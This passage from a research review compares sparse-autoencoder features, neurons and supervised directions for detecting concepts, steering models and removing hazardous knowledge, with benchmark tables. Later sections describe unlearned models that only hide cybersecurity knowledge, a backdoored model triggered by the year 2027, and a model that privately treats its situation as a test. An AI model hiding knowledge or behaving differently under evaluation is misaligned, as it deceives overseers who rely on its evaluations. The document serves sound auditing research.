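| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
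| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Much of the SAE's weakness at detection came from choosing features by their descriptions. Using the labelled examples to choose the feature instead raised the SAE's AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the supervised directions. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, so many of these concepts were probably easy to recognise from vocabulary.

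Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern when they used neurons chosen without labels to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. This makes them a reasonable first choice when someone needs a detector before there is time to label anything. The experiment doesn't show whether SAE features chosen the same way would do better.

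### Steering towards a concept

In AxBench's steering test, a model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers push it towards an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

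An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others.

An answer that avoids a zero scores at least 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5 percent of answers avoided one. With prompting, at least 45 percent did. Steering with an SAE feature therefore usually either failed to introduce the concept or ruined the answer.

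Although the linear probe was trained on labels and was among the best detectors, it steered worse than the SAE features. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a concept of strength c adds c to the first of two coordinates, and something unrelated adds the same amount n to both. The vector is then (c + n, n). The ideal probe direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives exactly c. But adding (1, −1) to the vector also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference between the average vectors with and without the concept is (1, 0), which is less exact for detection but better for steering.

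ReFT-r1 avoids this problem by training its direction partly to make the model write the desired responses. It beat SAE features in 82 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, while the difference of averages beat them in 59 percent. So a supervised direction can steer much better than an SAE feature, but mainly when its training includes steering.

### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which make related words more likely. One feature detected "primary" well, but steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school". Steering with a feature for hair, at a suitable strength, produced a coherent sentence about a girl in a crowd.

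To find output features, they multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that scores next tokens and list its top 20 tokens. They then turn the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in P. If a push takes a token from almost zero probability to the top of the ranking with a probability of 0.5, the feature scores about 0.5. This takes one extra run of the model and no labelled data.

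The table gives AxBench scores for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, from Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, from Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

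Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but part of it did not come from filtering, because their unfiltered scores were already well above AxBench's. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also discards every concept whose feature fails the threshold, while the supervised methods' averages include those concepts. A fairer test would score ReFT-r1 and LoRA on only the remaining concepts.

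Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the features' labels instead. They relabelled features using Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", matching each tag to the features that fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. On several forums, steering with the matched features came close to AxBench's LoRA score but fell short of prompting. Dropping their output-score filter, which tests a feature's effect directly, made only a modest difference, so a good label may matter as much as that test.

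They kept at most 50 of the best matches from each forum, so their result shows what well-labelled features can do, not how often an SAE has a feature for a given concept. They also call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

Both replies used one feature at a time. Splitting gives a reason to use several, and Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested sets of features. They ranked features by how differently these behaved on contrasting examples, using four existing rules. Their own addition brings in features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, with less weight for weaker resemblance. The figures are success rates in percent, and the ranges cover the four rules:

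| Edit | Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | Sentiment, Gemma 2 2B | Detoxification, Llama 2 7B | Detoxification, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 38.5 | 62.8 | 62.5 |
| Difference of averages | 45.0 | 42.5 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| Linear probe | 47.6 | 44.8 | 71.4 | 63.5 |
| SAE features | 45.1–65.6 | 44.4–50.0 | 72.3–80.8 | 71.3–73.8 |
| SAE features with neighbours | 47.3–66.9 | 46.4–50.5 | 74.5–85.3 | 73.3–75.5 |

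Here SAE features nearly always beat the supervised directions, sometimes by a wide margin. But they used the same labelled examples, so the result supports combining labels with a dictionary rather than doing without labels. The gain sometimes came with lower fluency. For sentiment in Llama, one rule raised success to 59.7 percent but lowered fluency from 4.43 to 3.98, while the difference of averages lowered it only to 4.37.

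Liu and colleagues also used large sets, of between 100 and 1,500 features, and success levelled off or fell as they added more. When they swapped half of the top 100 features for random lower-ranked ones, some of the new sets steered better. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide, and steering with a set this large is very different from finding one feature that represents one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* had already reported a good result for SAEs on a much narrower task.

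Neurons may need less preparation, since they require no training or labels. Shone and Dunlap found that adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They chose neurons partly by their contribution to the output, the same property that Arad and colleagues look for in features. This is a good result, but how good depends on the trained method, since AxBench scores for supervised directions ranged from 0.026 to 0.543.

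### Success at one strength

AxBench penalises an edit that makes a model ignore its instructions or write badly, but it doesn't check whether the edit introduces a second, unrelated behaviour. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows why that check matters. The hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, and many researchers who accept it also assume that moving further along a direction gives more of the same concept.

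Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths, so that adding α₁v steered a language model towards one task, α₂v towards another, and so on. One task was to write with negative sentiment. Each strength steered the model towards its own task and not towards the other three.

The layers after the edit make this possible because they are not linear. Suppose a later layer takes the strength α along some direction and computes

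response = ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

The response is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and returns to 0 from 3 onwards. A second behaviour with thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 would appear only at strengths between 4 and 6. Someone who tested this direction at a strength of 2 would see only the first behaviour and might conclude that the direction isolates it.

In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered for their own task but steered for an unrelated third task when added together. Editing two traits at once, or steering with a set of features that were only tested separately, may therefore have unexpected effects.

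Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they show that a direction can have several effects, not that SAE features or neuron output vectors usually do. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to regard SAE directions or differences of averages as more natural, especially since vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. Nobody has settled how common the problem is, so experimenters should measure the target and the side effects at every strength and in every combination that people will use. This is especially important for pushes outside a unit's normal range, such as the personality edits at five times a feature's largest activation.

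### Removing hazardous knowledge

The usual test of removal is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) defines the goal as lowering accuracy on these questions while preserving it on general tests such as MMLU.

A supervised method can do well on this measure. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) used one set of texts to forget and another to retain, and steered Zephyr 7B's activations away from the first. Accuracy fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent on the cybersecurity questions and from 58.9 to 58.1 percent on MMLU. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the edit removed about 92 percent of the model's advantage over guessing on the cybersecurity questions and 2.5 percent on MMLU.

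Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, in which holding SAE features related to biological weapons at fixed values was less effective than existing methods at making a model forget material on that subject.

No published study seems to have removed WMDP knowledge with both SAE features and neurons and compared the damage. The nearest comparison is the privacy test by Chen and colleagues, in which SAE features did better than neurons.

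Neuron experiments on harmless facts suggest that removal would be difficult. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work of Shone and Dunlap, says that the researchers had to suppress between 44 and 273 neurons per fact to make a model lose 15 of 18 test facts. When they suppressed the neurons behind the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. This would count as a success on a test that checks only for right answers, although the model still named a Latin American writer.

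### Hidden or removed?

A low score on WMDP shows only that a model doesn't pick the right letter. Shone and Dunlap studied 23 models trained to forget the cybersecurity material, some of which scored close to 25 percent on the usual test. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before that training.

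A model that had lost the knowledge would do this about a quarter of the time if it ranked the answers at random. The true baseline is probably somewhat higher, because wording alone can make an answer more likely, and the model may have got some earlier questions right for that reason. Testing a model that had never seen the material would give a better baseline.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In some, text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's later processing, much as a backdoor trigger would. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers before later layers suppressed it. Small internal changes restored some of the suppressed answers in several models, which would hardly be possible if the training had erased them. An earlier study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger also found that models could regain 88 percent of their original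 accuracy on facts that training had supposedly removed.

Hiding knowledge can be enough when people can reach a model only through a company's service, but it offers much less protection when they can download the weights and change them. Redirecting activations, or ablating a neuron or an SAE feature while the model runs, leaves the knowledge in place because it doesn't alter the weights. Deleting a neuron's weights is permanent, but it may also delete something harmless. For instance, the neuron for the name John supports a harmless fact as well as one about password cracking.

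### When there are no labels

Labels are now easy to get for a concept that someone can name. AxBench's examples cost less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 for one concept cost under a cent. Unsupervised methods are still necessary when nobody knows what to label, or when the available data can't separate two attributes, as with the biographies of male professors and female nurses.

Hidden behaviours are a clear case. Shone and Dunlap gave Claude Opus 5.5 the task of working out what other researchers, or they themselves, had trained into 58 modified models. 凤凰网 gives the success rates for three sets of tools, with three audits of each model:

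| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that the training changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. A labelled direction could not have helped, because nobody would have thought to label examples of this behaviour. The method needs the original model for comparison, and the experiment included no SAE.

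SAE features can also suggest concepts that nobody had in mind. Natural language autoencoders now compete with both approaches. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. Agents that used these descriptions also beat the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.
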